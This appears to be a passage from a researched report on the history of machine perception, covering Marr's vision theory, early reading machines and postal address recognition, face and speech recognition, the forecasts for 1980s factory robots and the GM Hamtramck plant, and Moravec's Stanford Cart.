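| Brightness | 18 | 22 | 18 | 22 | 58 | 62 | 58 | 62 |
| Second difference, unsmoothed | 8 | −8 | 8 | 32 | −32 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| Smoothed brightness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
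| Second difference, smoothed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

For separate pixels, the equivalent of the second derivative is the second difference, which is the sum of a pixel's two neighbours minus twice the pixel itself. In the unsmoothed row it changes sign five times, four of them because of the weave. Smoothing replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, so pixel 4 becomes (18 + 2 × 22 + 58) / 4 = 30. Its second difference is then 20 + 50 − 2 × 30 = 10. Only one sign change remains, between pixels 4 and 5, where the two cloths meet.

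Marr and Hildreth used a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, G, for the smoothing and combined both steps into one filter:

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the pixel being processed, and σ sets the width of the smoothing. The program multiplies the brightness of each nearby pixel by the filter's value at that distance and adds up the results. The symbol ∇² stands for the Laplacian, a second derivative that treats all directions alike, so one filter can find edges at any angle. The filter locates an edge accurately if brightness changes at a steady rate along it, but otherwise the zero-crossing can shift to one side of the edge.

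A small σ picks up fine detail, and a large one picks up blurred shadows. The program therefore combined the results from several sizes, on the assumption that a real change in the scene would show up in the same place at more than one size. Marr also compared the filter's output with published recordings from cells in the visual system, and the two matched quite well for an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar.

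A weakness of the method is that zero-crossings also occur where there is no obvious edge, as the University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Zero Crossing Detector* points out. For example, one can appear between two upward steps in brightness, where the brightness is changing most slowly.

### What Marr predicted

In most of the book's statements about the future, Marr commits to a line of research. He wanted to build one system that combined all the visual processes he and his colleagues understood, but wrote that much remained to be done before anyone should attempt it. The 1980 paper had the narrower aim of deriving the first part of the primal sketch and explaining some findings about early human vision. Neither aim can be counted as a forecast that missed its date.

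The book does predict that new chips would eventually provide enough computing power for real-time vision, though Marr thought the necessary sensors and technology would not be available for several years. He was right. In the mid-1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University built a machine that computed depth from several cameras at video speed, and it began by applying a filter like Marr and Hildreth's.

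Marr estimated that he and his colleagues "probably understand 20%-25% of the whole process already". His boldest prediction was that the rest would be "of the same character", and he was willing to bet money on it. He gave no deadline, but the prediction can still be checked against the methods that eventually worked.

The purpose of Marr's three-dimensional model was to recognise objects from their shape, so that counts as part of his prediction. His theory did not cover everything people now call object recognition. Marr wrote that it did not address naming objects or knowing what they are for. It could not explain, for instance, why two chairs with very different shapes are both chairs.

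### The parts that lasted

The work on early vision has held up best. In his foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision*, Marr's former student Shimon Ullman traces the popular Canny edge detector back to Marr and Hildreth's approach. Later stereo programs kept looser versions of Marr and Poggio's two constraints. However, *System-level brain modeling* (2025) criticises their original stereo model for assuming that every surface has a fixed orientation relative to the eye.

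A more basic objection to the 2½-dimensional sketch was that a machine rarely needs a full reconstruction of the visible surfaces. From the late 1980s, Ruzena Bajcsy, Yiannis Aloimonos, Dana Ballard and others argued for active vision, in which a machine moves its camera to get the information it needs for its task. A robot reaching for a cup can keep the cup in the centre of its view and move its hand until it reaches the cup, without working out the shape of whatever is behind it.

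Marr knew that houseflies see in much this way. A fly lands when its view expands fast enough, and it chases a mate using little more than the direction and speed of a small patch in its view. He thought it very unlikely that a fly represents surfaces at all, but believed that human vision was more general. He also admitted that recomputing the whole sketch after every eye movement was wasteful, though he thought this wouldn't matter if the machinery was fast enough.

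Full reconstruction was too slow in the 1980s, so the objection was strong for anyone building a robot. Cheap computing has since weakened the argument that it takes too much computation. Microsoft's Kinect, a games accessory released in 2010, measured the depth of a whole scene many times a second and then searched the result for the player's body. The objection about purpose still stands, because many tasks need only a small part of what a full reconstruction contains.

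### Recognition by another route

The last stage, the three-dimensional model, stalled. To use it, a program had to find an object's axes in an ordinary photograph, which required cleaner outlines than programs could usually extract. And many everyday things, such as a crumpled coat or a bush, have no useful axes. Programs with similar models worked mainly in narrow settings. For his doctorate at Stanford, for example, Rodney Brooks built a program to find aircraft in aerial photographs. By 2009, according to Ullman, researchers had spent about a decade working almost exclusively on recognising objects by their appearance in images rather than by their three-dimensional structure.

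The neural network behind the 2012 advance went further, because nobody programmed it to find edges, surfaces or axes. Its first layer learned to detect edges, much as Marr would have expected, but it could name an object without reconstructing surfaces. It may not have needed much information about shape either. In 2018 researchers in Tübingen tested networks of this type on a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. The networks tended to label it an elephant, whereas people mostly go by the shape.

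Marr had rejected recognition by features because it would work only if objects of the same class formed a compact cluster when plotted by their features, and he thought this was "just not true" in such a complex visual world. Yet the last step of the 2012 network relies on a very similar condition. It scores each category with a weighted sum of the features and picks the highest score, so each category occupies a single region of the plot, without dents or holes. Marr was right about the features people had thought of, but training found features that made this simple method work.

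Marr therefore lost his bet for machines, since learned features, not more theories like the one for stereo, worked for the rest of the problem. For human vision the bet is still open. Poggio wrote in his afterword to the 2010 edition that "we still do not understand the brain". He also called learning an "intriguing and interesting omission" from the book and was sure that Marr would have corrected it with more time. The omission is strange because learning had been Marr's first subject. *Memory, modelling and Marr*, a commentary on one of his early papers, recalls that he had proposed a way for the cortex to learn categories without a teacher.

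### The levels after the stages

Marr's defenders can reply that the three levels were meant for explaining a system, not for building one. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that each level contributes something the others can't. The top level, for example, shows how a mechanism's surroundings determine what it has to compute. Marr himself wrote that there was "no real recipe for this type of research".

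This defends the levels well, but not the stages, which Marr did offer as a framework for building vision systems. He also expected good theory to come before good machines, and blamed years of wasted effort on programmers who had started with a mechanism. *Multi state neurons* (2025) describes the growth of neural networks as a rejection of this approach, because their builders skipped the upper two levels and tried things out to "see what works". Trying things out worked better for recognising objects. Pillow (2024) criticises the levels even as a framework for neuroscience, partly because Marr favoured the top one over the other two.

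The levels have nevertheless found a new use, because people now have trained networks that work in ways they do not understand. Marr had warned that recording the activity of single components in a computer would probably not reveal what they were doing. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later tried this on a simple microprocessor running *Donkey Kong* and other games. They knew every connection on the chip, but standard methods from neuroscience did not reveal how it processed information. *The Giant Hippocampus* argues that current attempts to interpret AI systems repeat the mistake by collecting correlations without first asking what the system computes.

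Other recent work finds the boundaries between the levels hard to draw. A cash register's rule for carrying digits is easy to separate from its gears, but in a neural network the same connection strengths determine both the procedure and how the machine carries it out. Explanations of such systems may therefore cross levels, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls the scheme useful but "a leaky abstraction", because researchers must justify where they draw each boundary. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about whether AI systems could be conscious, divides the hardware level into three: a system's internal causal structure, the functions that keep an organism alive, and its interaction with its environment.

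*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses Marr's levels to argue that a theory based on symbols and rules can correctly describe the problem people are solving, even if something like a neural network solves it. If so, the success of neural networks counts against Dreyfus's opponents only where they claimed that the mind, or a machine that matched it, must run on such rules.

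## Which perceptual tasks were automated early, and why those?

Companies had been selling machines for one narrow visual task, reading print, for more than 25 years when Marr's general theory of vision appeared in 1982. The first commercial reader went into use at Reader's Digest in 1955. US post offices had machines for reading printed addresses by the late 1960s, and machines for reading handwritten ones in 1997. Reading is a perceptual task, so any test of Moravec's paradox has to account for these machines. They read much worse than people, but they were worth buying because their owners controlled much of the input and had people deal with the rest.

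### Print designed for machines

*Character Sensing As An Input To Machine Translation* (Heasly, 1957) describes several reading machines installed by Intelligent Machines Research, the company behind the Reader's Digest machine. One read receipts from petrol stations. Each credit customer had a plastic card embossed with an account number, and the card printed the number on the receipt through carbon paper. The designers chose digits to suit the machine, with bold strokes that would survive a light impression and no small enclosed spaces that could fill with ink. Each digit differed from every other by at least two strokes, so a smudge that added or hid one stroke produced a shape that matched no digit, and the machine rejected it.

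The account number also had an extra digit that made up for many of these rejects. Suppose the company picks it so that all ten digits add up to a multiple of ten. If the machine can read only nine digits and they add up to 43, the missing one must be 7. (The real scheme was slightly more elaborate.)

The Reader's Digest machine had the harder task of reading names and addresses that clerks had typed on cards, at 150 cards a minute. Banks controlled the input even more tightly. In 1956 the American Bankers Association recommended magnetic ink for the machine-readable characters on cheques, which allows a machine to ignore pen marks and rubber stamps.

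*Automatic Character Recognition*, Mary Elizabeth Stevens's 1961 survey for the US National Bureau of Standards, ranked the factors that made a reading machine practical. Print quality came first and the size of the character set second. The recognition method, "however simple or however sophisticated", mattered far less. In one US Navy test, typists in the field used a slightly modified typeface and were told not to type over mistakes. After the testers removed badly prepared documents, the machine read at least 80% of the rest and misread about one character in 300.

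Heasly did not expect a good reading machine for blind people soon, because it would have to read almost anything in print. The Optophone of 1912 had avoided this problem by turning the shapes of letters into sounds, a code its users had to learn. In 1976 the inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced a machine that could recognise most common typefaces. It scanned a page and read it aloud, as Vice's *how computers learned to read* recounts. Kurzweil had no control over how publishers printed their books, but a listener could often guess a word the machine got wrong.

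### What a reject is worth

A reading machine can fail by misreading a character, which is an error, or by returning no answer, which is a reject. A machine that never rejects and reads 98% of handwritten digits correctly would misread about one in ten five-digit US ZIP codes, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.90. If it can pass doubtful codes to a clerk, it needs to be accurate only on the codes it keeps.

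Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at Bell Labs chose to automate handwritten digit recognition partly because it was a relatively simple task for machine vision, with black-and-white images and only ten possible answers. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), they trained a neural network mainly on 7,291 handwritten digits from mail that had passed through the Buffalo post office. The network scanned each image with small feature detectors that used the same connection strengths at every position, so it had only 2,578 separate values to learn for its 98,442 connections.

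The network misread 3.4% of the test digits. That figure includes 700 printed digits, all of which it got right, so it misread about 4.6% of the handwritten ones. When it rejected the most doubtful 9% of the handwritten digits, its error rate on them fell to 1%. If errors and rejects on different digits are unrelated, these rates would give the following results for 1,000 handwritten ZIP codes:

| | Read correctly | Misread | Passed to a clerk |
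|---|---|---|---|
| Machine must always answer | 790 | 210 | 0 |
| Machine may reject digits | 593 | 31 | 376 |

The network would probably have done somewhat worse in a real post office, because Le Cun and colleagues had set the reject thresholds using the test digits. Postal contractors had also found each ZIP code and separated it into digits, which was itself a hard task. Mistakes in separating the digits caused about half of the network's errors.

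Even a machine that rejects most letters can save money. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* puts the cost of sorting 1,000 letters at more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. If every letter goes through the machine first, it saves money as long as it reads at least 91 in 1,000, leaving aside the cost of misdirected mail. A machine that accepts 624, as in the table, cuts the cost from $55 to about $26.

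The figures in the National Bureau of Standards survey lead to a similar result for entering text into a computer. Entering 100,000 words by hand cost $2,500, compared with a total of $1,100 using a machine that rejected 40% of the words. Potential customers still insisted on no more than one error in 100,000 characters, although their own keypunch operators could make one in 500 if nobody checked their work.

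*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a cheque reader that a bank considered worth using once it could read half of the cheques with less than 1% errors. In a test on business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%.

### Handwritten addresses

The early postal readers handled only machine-printed addresses. Thomas Hartley, an engineer at the electronics company Philco, recalls in *Tales from the Vault Postal OCR System* that the company's 30 machines read the city and state and sorted over 4 billion pieces of mail in one year, more accurately than people at keyboards. Later models read the whole address and, according to GAO's *A Comparative Review of Optical Character Readers Used in Mail Processing* (1984), could supply a missing ZIP code if the address was in their directory.

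Handwriting was much harder, partly because people write all over the envelope. Saldarini (1999), in *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system*, explains that the software first found the block of text containing the address. It then looked for the city and state, ZIP code and street until it had enough information to assign an eleven-digit code. These parts can be used to check one another, much like the extra digit on the petrol card. For example, if the last digit of a ZIP code could be a 1 or a 7, the street name can show which is right if only one of the two areas has a street with that name.

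The software went into use nationwide in 1997. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, gave its own history of the read rates in *Mailing Systems Technology*. Other read rates come from Mayer's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999), USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013), and an Associated Press story that the Bible-study site SABDA reposted.

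| Date | Handwritten mail read | Rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2% | 98% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| During the 1997 rollout | 10–14% | 86–90% | SABDA |
| End of 1997 | 23% | 77% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| July 1999 | 53% | 47% | Mayer |
| 2000 | 70% | 30% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| 2004 | Over 80% | Under 20% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| 2013 | Nearly 98% | About 2% | USPS |

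The early figures do not fully agree. Mayer gives the 2% rate for 1997, and in February 1999 a software supplier told Saldarini that the system was accurate on 30 to 40% of handwritten addresses. The Associated Press mailed 20 test letters, and the machine sorted four correctly. The announcements also leave out error rates, although one upgraded version of the software sorted 45% of handwritten letters with 2% errors.

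Starting in 1994, the Postal Service opened 55 remote encoding centers, where clerks looked at pictures of envelopes the machines had rejected and typed in the addresses. The centers handled 19 billion images in 1997 but only 2.4 billion in 2012. By then two centers were left, and one of them was about to close. The Postal Record (2022) reports that a clerk at the center that stayed open took about four seconds per image. Some of the remaining addresses were hard for reasons other than handwriting. One sender had given the address as a yellow house across from a gas station, and the clerk forwarded the letter to the local post office in case somebody there knew the house.

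The clerks also helped label images for training AI systems. Labels were costly even for testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* proposed collecting a million handwritten images from at least 120 sites to measure how many the machines could read, but measuring errors on only a smaller sample because checking every answer would have been too expensive.

### Faces

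Research on matching faces also began by dividing the work between people and machines. Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe's company, Panoramic Research, proposed a feasibility study of a "simplified face recognition machine" in January 1963. The documents in *A Facial Recognition Project Report* went to a CIA front organisation. In the system that followed, a person marked points such as the corners of the eyes on each photograph, and the computer compared the distances between them. In *Man-Machine Interaction in Human-Face Identification* (1972), Goldstein, Harmon and Lesk at Bell Labs had a person describe up to ten features of a face, such as nose length, while the computer searched 255 faces for the best matches.

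Both earlier systems relied on a person to find the facial features. Takeo Kanade's 1973 thesis at Kyoto University described a program that found them by itself and, in a test with 20 people, identified 15. In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland at MIT published the eigenface method, which calculates the main ways in which a set of face pictures differ from their average, without looking for eyes or noses. The program represents each new face as a short list of numbers, which are the amounts of each difference to add to the average, and looks for the stored face with the most similar list. In a test with 16 people, it was right about 96% of the time when only the lighting changed, but 64% when the size of the face in the picture changed.

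The US government followed with independent tests of face recognition programs in the 1990s, and *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) reports some of them. With the threshold set to accept one impostor in a thousand, the best program of 1993 failed to recognise 79% of genuine matches. By 2006, the figure was 1% on good photographs. Accuracy still depended heavily on the conditions in which photographs were taken. In the 2002 test, with a threshold that accepted one impostor in a hundred, the best programs confirmed about 90% of identities from indoor photographs and about half from outdoor ones.

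Border gates suited face recognition. Australia introduced them in 2007 for travellers with electronic passports, who stand still in good light and look at a camera. The gate compares the traveller's face only with the passport photograph, and an officer deals with anyone it can't match. Police searches are riskier because the program compares one face with a whole collection and returns the most similar candidates, even if the right person is absent. Human review helps only if someone checks the result properly. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a program matched his licence photograph to a poor image from a shop camera.

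### Speech

Early speech recognisers also relied on a tiny vocabulary. In 1952 Bell Labs had a machine that recognised spoken digits, and *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a 1960 essay by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, gives its accuracy as 98%. Licklider thought a useful system would need about 2,000 words and reported that several organisations would gladly agree to build one in five years if people spoke clearly and without an unusual accent. In 1967 a new IBM device recognised the words one through nine, according to Science News.

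John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, attacked hopes for speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away," he wrote (quoted in IEEE, 2021). He argued that people guess much of what they seem to hear. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises his example of a noisy train, where a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would require a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. According to Furui, this view led Bell Labs to stop its speech research for several years.

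Pierce was right about the timing, since speech recognition programs did not match professional transcribers until about 2016. But like Dreyfus, he overestimated how much understanding the programs would need in addition to the sound.

Speech recognition relied heavily on word statistics instead. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) describes how an IBM group obtained them by counting three-word sequences in a body of text. Any sequence missing from the text would have had a probability of zero, so the program also used counts of pairs and single words. The group promised its managers a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary by 1984 and delivered it. Users had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices.

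Rejects are less useful in dictation than in sorting mail, because the speaker has to stop and correct each one. They are more useful in handling telephone calls. In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T began using a system that detected five expressions, such as "collect" and "calling card", and transferred callers to an operator if it detected none of them.

### What the early tasks had in common

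The machines that reached routine use had several advantages, though none had all of them to the same degree:

| Task and date of routine use | Possible answers | Control over the input | Back-up for rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol receipts, 1950s | Ten digits per position | Purpose-made typeface | Check digit, then a clerk |
| Handwritten addresses, 1997 | Addresses in a directory | Very little | Clerk with a picture |
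| Operator calls, 1992 | Five expressions | Little | Operator |
| Passport gates, 2007 | Match or no match | Lighting and pose | Officer |
| Continuous dictation, 1997 | Tens of thousands of words | Headset and quiet room | The speaker |

Large sets of labelled examples were not essential at first. The designers of the petrol-receipt reader could specify each digit's strokes because they had chosen the typeface. Labelled examples became important when nobody controlled the input, as with handwriting, because programmers could not list all the shapes a digit might take. A fixed set of answers and a cheap way to handle rejects mattered throughout.

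### How good were the forecasts?

Several forecasts about these tasks are precise enough to score:

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1960: a 2,000-word recogniser in about five years | 1965 | IBM's 5,000-word system, 1984: about 19 years late |
| IBM group, about 1978: 5,000 words, with pauses | 1984 | Met |
| Postal Service manager, 1997: nearly a quarter of handwritten mail | End of 1997 | 23%: met |
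| Postal Service, 1999: 80% of handwritten mail | 2001 | Reached by 2004: up to three years late |
| Expected life of the first encoding center, 1994: ten years | 2004 | Still open in 2024: at least 20 years late |

The National Bureau of Standards survey quotes a vaguer 1959 forecast by O. N. Minot, who expected machines to perform "much more complicated tasks" of visual recognition within two to five years. Minot thought that tasks such as reading handwriting mostly lacked "the necessary economic push". The Postal Service provided such a push by sharing its savings with the contractors. But by 1999 it also had readers with 20 to 100 processors at each site, which no one could have bought in 1959 at any price.

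The more accurate forecasts came from people who had a working system or a narrow specification and left the difficult cases to others. Replacing the last clerks took much longer than expected. According to the Salt Lake Tribune (2016), the first encoding center was originally expected to run for ten years. In 2024, when machines could read about 99% of addresses, it still employed more than 730 people and received about 2.3 million images a day, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

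## Why did the robotized factory of the 1980s not arrive on time?

Factories looked like a good place for robots that could not see, because factory owners decide where each part lies and how it arrives. At the end of 1982 American factories had about 7,000 robots, most of which welded, painted or moved parts. Forecasters expected between 50,000 and 150,000 by 1990, including many that would assemble products, but the country had only about 37,000 in 1991. Weak perception kept most robots out of assembly. Faulty software, poor management and a fall in demand caused much of the rest of the shortfall.

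### The forecasts for 1990

Predictions of automatic factories predated the robot boom. Baudin, a consultant who writes about manufacturing, quotes an earlier Delphi survey whose experts expected entire plants to be fully automated and run by a central computer by 1985. The Japanese company Fanuc came fairly close in the early 1980s with a shop that machined parts overnight almost unattended, but people assembled the parts during the day.

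Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, collected the main forecasts for the United States and added their own. The other forecasts came from the Robot Institute of America (the industry's trade association); the investment analysts Paul Aron and Laura Conigliaro; a Delphi survey by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers; and Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation had built the first industrial robots. Hunt and Hunt also quoted wilder claims from *Newsweek* and the writers Cetron and O'Toole, mainly to show how misleading the press coverage was.

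| Forecast for 1990 | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000–100,000 robots | Hunt and Hunt | About 37,000 in 1991 |
| 75,000–100,000 robots | Robot Institute of America | As above |
| 94,000–95,000 robots | Aron | As above |
| 122,000 robots | Conigliaro | As above |
| 150,000 robots | Engelberger; Michigan Delphi survey | As above |
| About $2 billion in yearly sales | Aron; Conigliaro; Michigan Delphi survey | $517 million in orders |
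| 800,000 jobs making robots | *Newsweek* | 1,345 in 1989 |
| Up to 1.5 million robot technicians | Cetron and O'Toole | Would have meant about 40 per robot |

The robot count and order figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), and the number of jobs comes from the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*. Hunt and Hunt thought the other forecasts were a little high, but even their own minimum was too high. The trade magazine Assembly reported about 158,000 robots in 2005, so the forecasts of 150,000 came true roughly fifteen years late.

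Hunt and Hunt expected robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990, or about two per robot. At that rate, 37,000 robots would have eliminated about 74,000 jobs. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, had discussed such losses as a problem of transition. In an article the next year, they estimated that existing robots could in theory replace 1 million of the country's 8 million factory operators, and that robots with basic sight or touch could replace 3 million, though this would take at least twenty years. These estimates rested on a survey of 16 companies. They also thought it "conceivable" that robots would replace almost all operators by 2025, which was too tentative to count as a firm forecast. That did not happen, and American manufacturing still employed more than 12 million people in 2025.

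### What General Motors tried

General Motors (GM) planned to increase its robots from 302 in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990. Only 17 did assembly in 1980, but GM wanted 5,000 assembly robots by 1990. Ralph Behler, who directed GM's work on robotics and machine perception, expected the same shift in *Assembly and machine loading will dominate General Motors robotics programme* (1981) and said research was now concentrating on sensing. GM scheduled about three-quarters of the assembly robots for after 1985, which suggested to Hunt and Hunt that these robots depended on technology that did not exist yet, or on a reorganisation of the factory floor. It is unclear how close GM came to 14,000.

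Roger Smith, who became GM's chairman in 1981, hoped automation would cut labour costs and help the company catch up with Japanese carmakers. The Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* quotes him as saying, "Automation came along just in time to save us."

Accounts of what this cost vary widely. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) gives that sum for ten years. A course project at the University of Texas gives $42 billion for 1980 to 1987, but that covered re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones. Robots can account for only a small part of either figure. Hunt and Hunt cite an estimate of $2.5 million for a welding system with twelve robots, including design, equipment and installation, or about $208,000 per robot. At that price, all 14,000 robots would have cost about $2.9 billion.

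Detroit-Hamtramck, the best-known of the new factories, opened in 1985 to build luxury cars. GM planned for 4,500 workers and 260 robots to make 60 cars an hour there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). Susumu Uchikawa, an adviser from Toyota, had warned that GM was loading a new plant and a new workforce with too much untested automation, according to the book *Comeback*, as cited by Lean Blog. In the book's account, driverless carts then veered off course, robots put Buick bumpers on Cadillacs, GM had to send cars to an old plant for repainting, and the line stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults.

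The most famous story about Hamtramck is that its robots painted each other instead of the cars. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* credits the story to *Rude Awakening*, a book by the car-industry analyst Maryann Keller, and presents it as something Keller saw. *Comeback* also tells it. In a comment on Lean Blog, an engineer who worked closely with the plant in the late 1980s was not sure whether the story was an urban legend, but said some spray may have landed on other robots. The University of Texas' *Results*, citing a 1991 magazine article, says the robots also dismembered each other.

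The accounts of stray paint are easy to believe, because painting robots of the time mostly repeated a recorded series of movements. If a car was missing or out of place, they sprayed whatever was there. The more violent accounts need better evidence.

### The low-tech plant at Fremont

NUMMI, GM's joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, did better with much less automation. It was an old GM factory that Toyota managed. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that it had the highest productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country. Hamtramck and another new plant near Detroit had more employees and lower productivity than many older factories owned by GM's American rivals. Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem."

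According to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*, Toyota put workers at NUMMI into teams, reduced the number of job categories, and gave workers more power to stop the line when they noticed a fault. MIT researchers later estimated that assembling a car took about 19 hours of labour at NUMMI and 31 at a conventional GM plant in Massachusetts. Robots cannot explain the difference, since neither plant relied on them heavily.

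The comparison with Hamtramck is less reliable because NUMMI built a small car based on the Toyota Corolla, which Toyota already knew how to make, while Hamtramck was launching several complicated luxury models in a new building.

Hamtramck's own recovery is better evidence. Larry Tibbitts, the plant manager, told IndustryWeek that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology had improved production. Workers also tried out new designs before production and suggested changes. The Cadillac Seville's bumper system went from 217 fasteners in the 1990 model to 34 in the 1992 model. Faults per car fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991. Yet the plant later had more than 1,100 robots, over four times as many as in the original plan, according to the trade magazine AD&P. The trouble in 1985 therefore came from trying to make so much new equipment work together at once, rather than from the number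 of robots.

### How much was perception to blame?

A robot without sensors moves to the place its program specifies, so somebody has to make sure the part is there. In the twelve-robot welding system, the robots cost $850,000, and the conveyors and the fixtures that held the car bodies in position cost another $400,000. The expense was worthwhile because the system made the same welds on thousands of bodies. Assembly involves many different parts, and each may need its own feeder and fixture. Some parts, such as hoses and wires, also bend when a robot grips them.

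Factory assembly also requires great reliability. Hunt and Hunt wrote that a robot might have to assemble a product of 8 to 16 parts perfectly for 14 hours a day. A robot that assembles one twelve-part product a minute handles about 10,000 parts in that time. Even if it places 99.9% of them correctly, it makes about ten mistakes a day. The laboratory robots of the 1970s had assembled pumps and toys, but nobody had needed them to do so all day.

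Vision did work for some narrow jobs. By 1987, GM and Ford had robots that used cameras to install windscreens on moving cars (Chicago Fed, *Robots*, 1987). This was easier than most of the assembly jobs in GM's plan because a windscreen is large, and both it and its opening have known shapes. Perception, along with the related difficulty of handling parts, was therefore probably the main reason robots did not take over most of those jobs.

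Poor machine perception is a much weaker explanation for the low number of robots overall. Excluding assembly robots, Hunt and Hunt's forecast for 1990 was still 40,800 to 76,200, more than the United States had for all purposes in 1991. Machine loading, the largest category in their forecast, also required well-placed parts, so perception may account for some of the remaining shortfall. But Japan had 176,000 robots in 1991, and its engineers had not solved vision either. Many Japanese robots were simpler than American ones, which makes the totals hard to compare but also shows that simple robots could be useful. The Chicago Fed and the Commerce Department both concluded that early American robots had often been too complicated.

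American companies had less reason to buy robots. The Commerce Department pointed out that the United States had plenty of cheap unskilled and semi-skilled labour, while Japan, Sweden and West Germany had shortages, and that older American machinery was harder to combine with robots. The industry also depended heavily on GM, which made up 40% of the market, according to Tech Monitor. When GM reconsidered its plans, sales fell from 6,748 robots in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986. GMFanuc, GM's joint venture with Fanuc and the country's largest robot seller, lost $90 million in orders from carmakers.

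At Hamtramck, software and organisation mattered more than perception. The plant's computers already had to keep track of which model was coming, so correct instructions would have been enough to stop a robot from putting a Buick bumper on a Cadillac. Better vision could also have caught that mistake, as a person would have. A simple detector could have stopped a painting robot when no car was present.

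Hunt and Hunt expected a lack of human understanding to limit the spread of robots more than a lack of new hardware, and this prediction held up better than their numerical forecasts. One company they interviewed had advertised for an engineer with robotics experience and received only one application that showed any.

### Tesla and the factories of 2026

In 2018 Tesla ran into some of the same problems in the former NUMMI plant. It had planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 on a highly automated line. It reached that rate only at the end of June 2018, after adding a simpler line in a large tent. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called excessive automation a mistake and wrote, "Humans are underrated." Tesla had already removed a complex network of conveyors that did not work. It had also built a robot to place fibreglass mats on battery packs, but the robot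 had trouble picking up the fluffy material. Tesla stopped using the mats after finding that the cars did not need them. The mats were a problem of perception and handling, while the conveyors were a problem of integration, as at Hamtramck.

Robots have nevertheless become far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes the standard counts. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* records more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The United States had 393,700 factory robots in 2024, more than ten times as many as in 1991 (IFR, 2025). Carmakers still bought more robots than any other American industry in 2025, taking 13,500 of about 38,000, according to the preliminary count in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). In China, the electronics industry bought the most, with 96,400, followed by carmakers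 with 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry with 78,700, according to the Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

These figures count robots by industry, so they don't show how much assembly is still manual. In carmaking, robots do most of the body welding and painting, but people still do much of the final assembly. Michigan Public (2019) visited a Volvo plant where workers attached drive shafts to petrol and hybrid engines, some with turbos and some for four-wheel drive. The workers checked each part number against a sheet of paper and switched between versions more easily than robots could.

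The Detroit-Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, builds electric vehicles. In 2026, soon after laying off more than 1,000 workers, GM installed about 50 robots there that can work next to people, and the union objected. According to the Miami Herald's *GM Cut 1,000 Workers at Its EV Plant, Then Added Robots*, the robots share the line with the remaining workers, who attach body panels to passing vehicles.

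## What did Moravec claim, and how did his own dated forecasts fare?

Hans Moravec spent much of the 1970s trying to get a robot to cross a room using vision. The work convinced him that seeing takes far more computation than reasoning. He estimated how much more, and used the estimate to forecast when robots would match lizards, mice, monkeys and people. From 1988 onward his forecasts of computer prices were good, but the household robots he expected by 2010 still do not exist.

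### The Stanford Cart

As a doctoral student at Stanford, Moravec took over the Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer. In 1970 it could follow a white line, but Moravec wanted it to steer around obstacles it had never encountered. At each stop the camera slid along a short rail and took nine pictures. The program picked out a few dozen distinctive points, such as the corner of a chair, and searched for the same points in the other pictures. Near points shift more than far ones when a camera moves, so the program could calculate each point's distance from its shift. It then planned a path around the objects it had located, drove the Cart about a metre, and started again.

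In his 2000 talk, Moravec says the Cart took five hours to cover 30 metres, but his 1983 technical account gives 20 metres for the same time. The Cart got through several indoor courses. On an outdoor run, it avoided two obstacles but hit a third, partly because the shadows had moved while the program was still processing the pictures.

At a million instructions per second, ten to fifteen minutes of computing per metre is 600 to 900 million instructions. Doing the same work at walking pace would have required a computer about a thousand times faster.

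### One name, four claims

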